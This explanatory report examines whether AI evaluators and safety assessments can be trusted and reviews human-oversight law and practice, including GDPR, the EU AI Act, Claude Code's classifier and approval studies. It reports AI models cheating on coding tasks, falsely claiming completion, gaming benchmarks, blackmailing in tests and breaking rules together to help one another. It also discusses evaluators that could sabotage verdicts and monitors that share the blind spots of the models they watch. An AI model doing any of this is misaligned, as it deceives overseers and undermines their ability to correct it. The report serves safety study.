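Anthropic discusses whether its models might deliberately undermine people's work in its risk reports and in its system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 concludes that the model has no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, although it may show limited misalignment in some contexts. Much of the argument draws on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training and the results of alignment tests, and it also considers whether the model could have undermined those tests.

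Anthropic rates the alignment risk from its later models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as very low. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports "no new concerning alignment properties". However, the risk has not fallen steadily. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's assessment of that model's risk as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview".

These ratings cover a model's general behaviour, so they don't show how often it would give a false verdict as an evaluator. Anthropic has searched for deliberate errors in a related setting, tests of Claude Opus 4.6's dangerous capabilities. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check 1,000 random transcripts from these tests for refusals and deliberate inaccuracy. A sample of this size would have about a 10% chance of including a behaviour that occurs once in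 10,000 transcripts.

The grader also came from the same family as the model. The forum post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes a similar criticism of the later card, arguing that agreement between related models may reflect only shared assumptions. It adds that some of the card's conclusions are stated more confidently than its methods justify, but that this doesn't show Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

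Anthropic's findings don't apply to other companies' models. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* cites an incident in which OpenAI's internal agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took unauthorised actions to help one another. The agents weren't working as evaluators, but the incident shows that AI systems can break rules together outside tests designed to make them do so.

### The price of suspicion

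Honest mistakes probably still account for most wrong verdicts. In 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming, and ordinary biases are easy to find in newer ones. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve bias tests on language-model judges. On average, the median 2026 judge changed 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond what chance would explain. A company that searched only for sabotage could overlook these much more common errors.

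A less common kind of error can still do as much expected harm as a more common one. In the example with 10,000 verdicts, if there is even a 0.1% chance that the evaluator is misaligned and would place its ten errors on the critical cases, deliberate errors add about as much to the expected harm as honest ones.

That doesn't justify treating every verdict as a possible attack. If the chance of misalignment is 1%, the expected loss without review is about $110,000, but having people review all 10,000 cases at $20 each would cost $200,000. Reviewing just the ten critical cases would cost $200. If the reviewers judged those correctly, the ten worst remaining errors would cost $100 in total. But someone other than the evaluator has to identify the critical cases, and missing one would add $10,000 to the expected loss at the same 1% chance of misalignment.

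Precautions against a misaligned evaluator can also make an honest one worse. Gupta and colleagues suggest hiding the consequences of verdicts from judges. But in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiment, knowing how serious an error would be helped models decide when to escalate. A misaligned evaluator would learn from the same information where its errors would do the most damage.

A company can avoid some of this conflict by having the evaluator report only its verdict and its confidence. An ordinary program then decides whether to escalate the case, based on how much harm an error would do in that type of case. The program can send the highest-stakes cases to a person whatever confidence the evaluator reports. The evaluator may still infer the stakes from the case itself, since a change to payment code is easy to recognise.

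## Can AI evaluators judge whether a more capable AI is safe to deploy?

Sending the highest-stakes cases to a person works only if the person can judge them. In example C, where an AI assessor judges whether a new model is safe to deploy, it is doubtful that a person could. One wrong approval could release a system that does irreversible harm, and that harm might be the first sign of the error. A person who made the final decision would still depend on AI systems to run the experiments, read the transcripts and write the arguments. Waiting has option value only if the developer learns something in the meantime, and much of that learning would come from the same AI systems.

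### What developers already hand over

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, describes in *Alignment is not solved* how much of this work the company's own models do. He considers automated auditing the best overall measure of a model's alignment so far. An AI agent is given a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or a model that will be shut down unless it harms people. The agent tries to get the model being tested to misbehave, and a separate language model judges the result. Leike calls the method very imperfect but says it has helped Anthropic decide how to reduce misalignment.

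During 2025, Claude models also took over reading most of the transcripts and writing almost all of the research code. In an informal poll late that year, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools.

AI evaluators at Anthropic therefore already produce and grade much of the evidence about new models, but Leike doesn't describe a model deciding whether to deploy another. This is the early stage of the research programme that Bowkis and colleagues sketch, when people still assemble the overall safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues note that this assessment can be quite informal, and could even be a staff survey like the one Anthropic conducted for Claude Opus 4.6.

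### How an assessment can fail without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues argue that a safety assessment could be catastrophically misleading even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. In their programme, each newly deployed agent helps to assess its successor, so an assessment has to estimate both whether the new agent is scheming and whether people will be able to check its research.

If an assessment correctly shows a high risk, or if the research finds no way to make the new agent safe, the developer at least knows not to deploy it. The danger is a convincing assessment that shows a low risk for a misaligned agent.

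Research tasks range from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success, and experts agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, but some are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly how they know. In fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, human judgement is systematically flawed. Adding reviewers won't fix this if they all tend to make the same mistake.

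A safety assessment needs at least two judgements of this kind: how much evidence a good result on a substitute measure, such as an honesty test, provides about the model's behaviour elsewhere, and how to combine many such results into one probability.

AI systems that are given only well-defined tasks still have to make judgement calls. An AI agent that looks for misbehaviour in another model has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret the results. A comment under *Alignment is not solved* makes the same point about programming, where a model decides what to plot and which patterns to flag. Most of these choices probably matter little, but a reviewer can't check them all and may not know which ones matter.

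### Why AI mistakes may be harder to spot

Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why mistakes made by AIs doing research may be harder to find. One, mentioned earlier, is that training on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Another is that AIs may make mistakes no human would. For instance, an AI agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. The file is easy to rename, but a reviewer who has never seen a person make this mistake may not look for it.

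AI agents also produce far more research than people do, which forces reviewers to hurry and creates more hidden connections between results. Agents that share weights, data and training are likely to share errors. Making a very capable system safe may also depend on arguments that people can't follow at all.

There is good evidence that models produce misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. But people caught these errors, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. They present no measurement showing that reviewers miss more errors in AI research than in human research.

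They do suggest ways to study the problem. Researchers could use tasks that an expert can check but a non-expert can't, and measure how much different kinds of AI assistance improve the non-expert's judgement. They could also have one team use an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them.

### Ten favourable studies and one shared assumption

Evidence can also mislead when every study is individually sound. Suppose a developer initially thinks a new model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Ten studies test it, and each comes out favourable with probability 0.9 if the model is safe and 0.3 if it isn't. All ten come out favourable. If the studies are independent, each one multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 0.9/0.3, or 3. Together they multiply the odds by 3^10, or 59,049, which leaves a 0.002% chance that the model is unsafe.

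Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the same assumption about how AI models behave, and there is a 10% chance that it is false. If it is false, all ten will look favourable whether or not the model is safe. The probability of ten favourable results is then

safe model: 0.9 × 0.9^10 + 0.1 ≈ 0.414

unsafe model: 0.9 × 0.3^10 + 0.1 ≈ 0.100

The chance that the model is unsafe is 0.100/(0.414 + 0.100), or about 19%. That is more than 10,000 times the chance given independent studies with identical results.

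The table shows the chance that the model is unsafe after different numbers of studies, all favourable:

| Favourable studies | If independent | With a 10% chance of a false shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 19% |
| 20 | About 1 in 3.5 billion | 32% |

In the last column, further successes after the fourth make the model look more dangerous. Even a safe model should fail one study in ten, so it would pass 20 working studies in a row only about 12% of the time. A perfect record therefore suggests that the studies can't detect a problem. This effect depends on how the assumption fails. If a false assumption made an unsafe model look exactly like a safe one, including the occasional bad result, the risk would level off at about 9%, and more studies of the same kind would not lower it.

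Using different kinds of evidence reduces the risk much more. If five of the ten studies relied on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption had an independent 10% chance of being false, the risk would fall from 19% to about 2.6%. With a single shared assumption, the developer would have to be more than 99.6% sure of it to bring the risk below 1%.

This arithmetic is easy because we know what the studies have in common. Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example in which ten papers all depend on one theory of AI behaviour, the persona selection model, and nobody allows for it. In practice, many such connections will be unknown. Agents trained with the same reward model may share its biases, and the people who review their papers may also have biases in common. Comparing papers in pairs may miss the problem, because a group of papers can be connected even if no two of them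 appear to be. A new capability can also make many papers wrong at once. For example, if a model learned to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't would fail.

One response is to base the assessment on a few key studies, which are easier to combine. But if an AI agent picks those studies, the developer has to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent design a few new studies that capture the findings of a large body of research. A second agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, which would show how much had been lost. They also mention Bayesian belief networks, which safety engineers can use to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another, though these networks can include only the connections someone has thought of.

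### When there is no second attempt

Feedback after release let OpenAI withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days. A much more capable misaligned system might do catastrophic damage before anyone noticed, or prevent its own withdrawal. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that AI agents evaluating such a system would have to make hard judgements about its safety reliably the first time.

Training the agents on human ratings wouldn't achieve this, because the ratings contain the errors the agents need to avoid. A developer could instead train them on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent that learned to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing new ones. But if people can't tell a good new test from a bad one, they can't confirm that the skill has carried over. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the training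 may not help at all.

The other option is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people evaluate work they couldn't evaluate alone, often by splitting it into smaller questions. Some of those questions will still be hard. Experts may disagree, for instance, about how far the results of an experiment on a specially trained model apply to a new one. Existing methods also don't cover how to combine the answers when their uncertainties are connected.

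Bowkis and colleagues show how an assessment could fail, but they don't estimate how likely that is. Someone could answer their argument by showing that an assessment needs fewer hard judgements than they think, that people can learn to check those judgements, or that a sequence of AI systems can correct its own mistakes before they become fatal.

### Starting with research that people can test

Carlsmith agrees that some alignment research is hard to evaluate, but he would start with research that experiments or formal proofs can check. His first goal is an AI that does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He thinks people are much more likely to be able to evaluate research at that level than the work of a superintelligence. Once AI systems could do the testable research, they could run huge numbers of experiments on how to evaluate the rest.

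Researchers could directly test the claim that people can't supervise hard judgements. For example, they could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields could reach those results with the model's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether people who missed them on their own could find them with AI assistance.

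Carlsmith also expects commercial pressure to help, because companies want AI to do other work that is hard to evaluate, such as biology. But he warns that the solutions may come too late, and that mistakes in other fields are usually less serious. A developer can repeat a failed training run meant to improve a model's abilities, but may not get a second attempt after relying on a flawed safety case.

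Carlsmith's plan reduces the number of hard judgements, but someone must still combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. He accepts that this would make a safety case for the first expert-level AI researcher partly conceptual. He is cautiously optimistic that it won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. If he is right, people might be able to do most of the remaining conceptual work themselves. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that people also combine connected evidence badly. Carlsmith's proposed experiments in string theory or philosophy would help only if their lessons also applied to safety assessments.

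### Ten alignment failures and 28 human researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested AI agents on the kind of research that Carlsmith would start with. They had the agents look for training methods that reduce known faults in language models, a task they chose partly because of the argument by Bowkis and colleagues. Benchmarks fixed in advance would determine whether a method worked, so mistakes would be less likely to get past human judgement.

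The ten faults included deception, sycophancy, privacy violations and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour and received a score. It then shared the result with the others and tried again.

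The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method had closed, much like the PGR in Anthropic's April experiment. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results, which penalises uneven improvement. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average would be 57% but the geometric mean only 40%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall.

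The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one benchmark for each fault hidden. They rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's general abilities. They also used Petri, an automated auditing tool, to test the best methods in conversations of up to five turns.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and improved almost all the Petri results. These checks make it unlikely that the agents had only found quirks in the benchmarks they were optimising. The evidence is stronger than that from Anthropic's April experiment, in which the best method produced no significant improvement on a production model.

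For comparison, 28 human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas.

The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflated it. If all 150 methods were equally good and random variation in the scores had a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. In Anthropic's most striking comparison, the agents' best method closed 85% of the deception gap and the average human proposal closed 20%. The agents' method did about 20% better than the best human proposal.

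The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, it imitated the benchmark's format in its training data or disguised a forbidden step. None of these attempts produced a method that the researchers reported as a success. But the monitor checking for cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have overlooked the same things as the agents. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model's reasoning still tends to reveal it, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

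One part of the experiment came closer to example C. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to reduce all ten faults in an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap, while the released model closed 72%. The Petri results are weaker evidence here than in the main experiment, because the agent was optimising them directly rather than being tested on them separately. The two models were also close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general capability.

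Chen and colleagues note that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. A very new or very rare fault may have no benchmark, so the agents would have nothing to improve. Other faults might appear only when a model works on a task for days, which would make each trial much slower. The researchers didn't test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks. They checked general ability only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, so the methods may have damaged other abilities.

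The experiment supports the first step of Carlsmith's plan by showing that AI agents can already do useful alignment research when the results are measurable. It doesn't answer the argument by Bowkis and colleagues, because no agent had to judge whether the evidence as a whole showed that a model was safe to deploy. Such agents could still help indirectly by giving human researchers more time for that judgement.

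### Leike's case for optimism

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues that alignment increasingly looks solvable. He was worried early in 2025, when new models often deceived people or cheated on tests. By the end of the year, automated audits rated newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as considerably better aligned. Simple changes to training often worked well. For example, after Anthropic added training data to stop its models from taking harmful actions in tests, such as blackmail, these actions fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

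Leike offers some evidence that the models' improvement did not come mainly from learning to recognise tests. Anthropic found a set of training data that was making Claude Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested, and removed it. The resulting model recognised tests less often and was also less misaligned. This suggests that most of the improvement was real, at least for Anthropic's models, although the company's later risk ratings have not fallen steadily.

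Leike agrees with Bowkis and colleagues about the hardest part. He says that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025, and that the company doesn't really know why. He also says that alignment is still in "easy mode" because people can read and understand what current models produce.

He thinks developers can avoid much of this difficulty. They only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. People should be able to understand the model's work because it is in their own field. Developers can also make more of the research measurable, let models try many ideas, and have them replicate the most interesting results many times.

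At least for some areas, this answers the claim that alignment research can't be measured, and the August experiment supports this answer. But replication mainly removes random errors. If the same model repeats a study with the same methods, the repetitions share the same assumptions, and ten favourable results may provide little more evidence than four. Leike also assumes that people who can understand a piece of research will notice its flaws, which Bowkis and colleagues doubt.

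### AI systems that improve their successors

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt considers what happens when people hand almost all of this work to AIs, including the strategic decisions. He hopes the first AIs to take over will be good enough to make their successors more trustworthy. They wouldn't need to be perfect, because in what he calls the "Basin of Good Deference", each generation is better aligned and wiser than the one before.

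If each generation has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous successor, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations is about 40%. If the chance starts at 5% but halves with each generation, the total chance stays below 10% however many generations follow. Greenblatt hopes for something like the second case. Bowkis and colleagues expect the research to become harder to supervise as AI systems improve, which could make the risk grow instead.

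Greenblatt writes that, given a good start, the AI systems would have a "pretty high chance (>90%?)" of managing the risks. He assumes that they have a small or moderate amount of time before outside dangers arrive, such as a month's lead over other developers, and that someone has already dealt with scheming and anything else that would make behavioural tests very misleading. His estimate therefore covers only handovers that meet these conditions. If a developer were 70% confident of a good start, and a bad start always ended in failure, a 90% chance of success after a good start would give a 63% chance of success overall.

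Judging whether the start is good enough is a safety assessment of the kind that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Greenblatt says he is very uncertain how to estimate whether deference would go well. He expects good tests to be hard to design because they must cover work that people can't check. Reviewers might need many months or years to evaluate a project that would take people several years, even if AI systems could finish it much faster.

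He suggests training models with different amounts of human oversight and on tasks of different lengths, then measuring how well they behave on harder tasks that people can still check. If more oversight made little difference to their behaviour, a developer would have some reason to trust the models on tasks that people can't check. But the developer would still be extrapolating to work that nobody could evaluate.

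Greenblatt regards handing over in a rush as hugely risky and would much prefer more time, though he argues that the decision also depends on the alternatives. A developer with several years to spare would have little reason to accept a 63% chance of success. But if a more reckless developer were about to build an equally powerful system, the same odds might be the best available.

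## What do laws and deployed systems require before an AI verdict takes effect?

Lawmakers and companies have already had to decide which AI verdicts may take effect without human involvement. Lawmakers mostly consider how much a decision affects an individual, while the makers of AI agents focus more on what an action could destroy and whether anyone could undo the damage. Both usually rely on human approval for serious cases, so much depends on how well people review those cases.

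### Decisions about individual people

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The law's preamble gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online with no human involvement. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes the article as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as contractual necessity or the person's explicit consent. Under those two exceptions, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

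Article 22's threshold depends on the stakes for one person, not on whether the decision can be reversed. The article applies to a wrongly refused loan even if the bank can correct the mistake the next day. However high the stakes, it doesn't apply to an AI reviewer that approves a code change (example B) or an AI assessor that clears a new model for release (example C), because neither makes a decision about a particular person.

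Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if a company pays someone to click "approve" on every recommendation. To avoid that, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and their involvement must be more than a token gesture.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case (C-634/21) involved a woman who was refused a loan after the lender received her score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. If the court had agreed, the woman might have had no way to get an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain how the score worked and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to.

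In this report's terms, SCHUFA gave a verdict and the lender made a decision. The ruling treats the two as one when the decision follows the verdict closely enough. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that scores job applicants for employers who reject nearly everyone with a low score. The court didn't set a percentage of decisions that must match the score, but an employer can measure how often its recruiters depart from it. If they almost never do, it will be hard to argue that the recruiters are making the decisions.

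Article 22 has so far survived an attempt to loosen it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to it as part of the "Digital Omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU technology law. AK Europa objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the article's general ban. By March 2026, the change appeared to be gone from a draft by the Council, which represents the member states, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* confirms the removal.

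The Council agreed its negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Two summaries of that position, White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* and the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, mention no change to Article 22. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament also has a position, so the existing article still applies.

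In September 2026, California passed a narrower law that prohibits firing decisions made by AI alone. Mistaken firings are easier to discover than wrongly rejected applications, because the employee learns of the decision at once and knows their own work.

### Oversight duties that start in December 2027

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses, including screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and marking exams, and puts duties on the companies that build and use such systems. Article 14 requires builders to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also let them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. A separate article requires the organisation using the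 system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets its strictest requirement for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The second check adds little if both people mistake the same lookalike for the right person.

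None of these duties apply yet. They were due to take effect for the listed uses in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The compromise described in Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* moves the start date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the EU adopted this part of the package on 29 June 2026. Until December 2027, a European whom an AI evaluator rejects for a job must rely mainly on Article 22 and on older laws such as those against discrimination.

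### An AI that approves another AI's commands

Coding agents need many more decisions than credit agencies do. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, runs commands on a programmer's computer, some of which can delete files, publish private code or change a live service. It used to ask the programmer for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which an AI evaluator gives permission instead.

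The system sorts actions into three tiers. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without a check. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead without one, because the programmer can review them later in the project's version history. Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow or block the action. By default it has more than 20 rules for blocking, which cover irreversible destruction, sending data outside, weakening security and bypassing review on shared systems. The company skips the check in the first two tiers because a mistake there is impossible or easy to undo.

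The classifier works in two stages. A quick first pass errs toward blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic published the results of both:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The harmless actions came from 10,000 real commands by Anthropic's staff, and there were 1,000 artificial leaks. In only 52 real dangerous actions had an agent gone beyond what its user wanted. The 17% miss rate therefore represents about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

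The second pass makes the tool block far fewer safe actions but miss more dangerous ones. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 10,000 actions the second pass spares the agent about 810 needless blocks and lets through slightly more than one extra dangerous action, or one for about every 780 blocks avoided. That is worthwhile if the dangerous action would do less harm than 780 interruptions, as it might on a hobby project, but not on a hospital's database. Anthropic writes that the system doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

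When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. There are a few kinds of action the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside address. For those, the user has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally.

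Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps. Under this default, an AI verdict takes effect without a person's approval unless the user chooses otherwise, although Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

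Miss rates like these depend heavily on the test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a separate test of 128 deliberately varied scenarios, in which the classifier missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 19.8% of the others.

### Eight irreversible actions in a thousand

Whether people could approve every irreversible action depends on how many there are. The best available count comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which had Claude label a random sample of 998,481 actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

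Requiring a person to approve every action that can't be undone would take only about eight approvals per 1,000 actions, going by the first figure. That figure is rough, because Anthropic's privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the underlying data by hand and because reversibility is hard to label, as Waghmare and Sufi found. The 73% is an upper bound, because Claude tended to report human involvement where there was none. Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests that affected nobody.

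Even when few actions are irreversible, many tasks can include one. If an agent takes 100 actions to finish a task, and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of tasks will include at least one irreversible action. The real share is probably lower, because such actions cluster in certain kinds of work. Nearly half of the sample was software engineering, where version histories make many mistakes easy to undo. As agents move into finance, medicine and customer service, the share of actions that are irreversible will probably rise above 0.8%.

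People also seem to supervise complex work less. A human was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. In Claude Code, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users did so in over 40%, but they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and that governments shouldn't require approval of every action.

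Anthropic sells these agents, so it benefits from that conclusion. The evidence does support the conclusion for reversible work, but is much weaker for actions that can't be undone. If an agent wrongly emails 10,000 customers, a user who interrupts it 30 seconds later can do almost nothing about the emails already sent.

### Meta's product reviews

For years, employees at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, assessed whether its new features might violate users' privacy, harm children or spread dangerous content. In May 2025, the American public broadcaster NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements to meet before launch.

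Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine novel and complex ones. But the documents showed it was also considering automation in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Its European headquarters in Ireland would still make decisions about products and user data in the EU. In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, and its chief privacy officer told staff that the company needed fewer people in some areas because of automation.

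None of this shows whether the automated reviews are worse than the human ones, and a consistent process may well catch things that a hurried reviewer overlooks. But the plan depends on sorting features correctly before anyone has looked at them closely. The people who fill in the questionnaire want to launch, and may not know which of their answers matter. If a feature exposes teenagers to strangers, Meta could withdraw it within hours of noticing, but it might take months to notice, and it couldn't undo what had happened to the teenagers by then. Meta also now has fewer experienced reviewers to go back to.

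### Should a person approve whatever can't be undone?

Many companies and policymakers would require human approval before an AI takes an irreversible action. This rule is simple, and it puts the check before the harm. But it is too broad because it covers a trivial email, which can't be unsent, and too narrow because it misses a reversible fault that stays hidden for a year. A more basic concern is that approval may not stop many errors.

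Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a clearly dangerous command when a coding agent asked permission to run it. The 1,053 paid professional testers worked in a practice environment and knew that researchers were evaluating them, but not on what. Once in each session, the researchers replaced a permission request with a dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its classifier, which blocked 937 of them.

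The published counts also show what would have happened if both had checked each command and either could block it:

| Who checks | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| Person only | 13.6% |
| Classifier only | 89.0% |
| Both | 89.6% |

People caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. They caught 15% of the ones it blocked, so they did worse on the commands that most needed a second check. They might do even worse in real use if they assumed that anything reaching them had already passed a check.

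Fatigue explains part of this. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is one argument for requiring approval only for the few irreversible actions, though even early in a session testers approved about five in six dangerous commands.

There are good reasons not to take 13.6% as a general measure of human oversight. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and a programmer might look harder at a command that could erase their own work. Anthropic also ran the study itself and used it to justify a product change. But its data on ordinary use is consistent with the result. Users approve 97% of requests to run a single command, though most of these are presumably safe. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole task. People seem quite willing to disagree when they can judge the question and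 have reason to care about it, so it may be better to ask them to approve a plan that includes an irreversible step than to approve the step alone.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. A model also graded the harm on a single scale, from a reversible local mistake to irreversible damage to a whole company, so the grades don't separate the size of a loss from its permanence.

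Even a careless glance is worthwhile when the stakes are high. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a glance costs $1. If glances catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, they are worth the expense when a dangerous command would cost more than about $7,400. If a classifier has already checked the command and a glance catches only another 0.6% of the dangerous ones, that threshold rises to about $175,000. If a dangerous command would cost $1 million, a careful review that costs $20 and catches 90% of them saves an average of $880 net per command reviewed, compared with $135 for a glance without a classifier. The rule about irreversible actions is reasonable if "approve" means a careful review, but it is nearly useless if people can approve an action by just clicking.

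### When there is no time to think

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that someone who has seconds to decide, under fire and with incomplete information, is poorly placed to correct a machine, and that a strike can't be undone. He therefore sees the high stakes of war as a reason against leaving the final decision to a human, though people cite them as a reason for it.

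In Santoro's example, soldiers have a report that links a threat to a white van. When a white van appears, they have to judge whether it is a threat from weak signals such as its movements and how close it is to known threats. Santoro argues that if those signals are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers could in principle build them into a model. If they aren't, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress. Either way, someone has to choose between missing more attackers and killing more civilians. He thinks commanders should make that choice in advance, and people in the field should watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong rather than second-guess single decisions.

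Santoro expects the objection that combat is too varied for any model to learn, and replies that a situation too new for a model trained on a lot of data is probably too new for one exhausted person. That is a fair point about average accuracy, but it leaves out how errors combine. A hundred soldiers will misjudge an unfamiliar situation in different ways, while a hundred copies of one model may all fire on the same kind of harmless van. Monitoring for this helps only after the first few wrong strikes. Santoro also assumes that the operator knows nothing the system doesn't, which won't always be true of someone who can see the van. He offers no data on how often overrides are right.

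His argument is strongest where a decision is both permanent and urgent, but most permanent decisions aren't urgent. A company can wait a day before it deletes a database or fires someone, and a developer can take weeks to decide on a new model. A holding period can then give the reviewer the time that the soldier lacks.

### Reading the record afterwards

If people can't check every action beforehand, they might audit the records later. To see what that involves, Passi and Singh spent time in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test AI agents on routine analyses. Their report, *The Oversight Fallacy*, was published in July 2026 by the research institute Data & Society.

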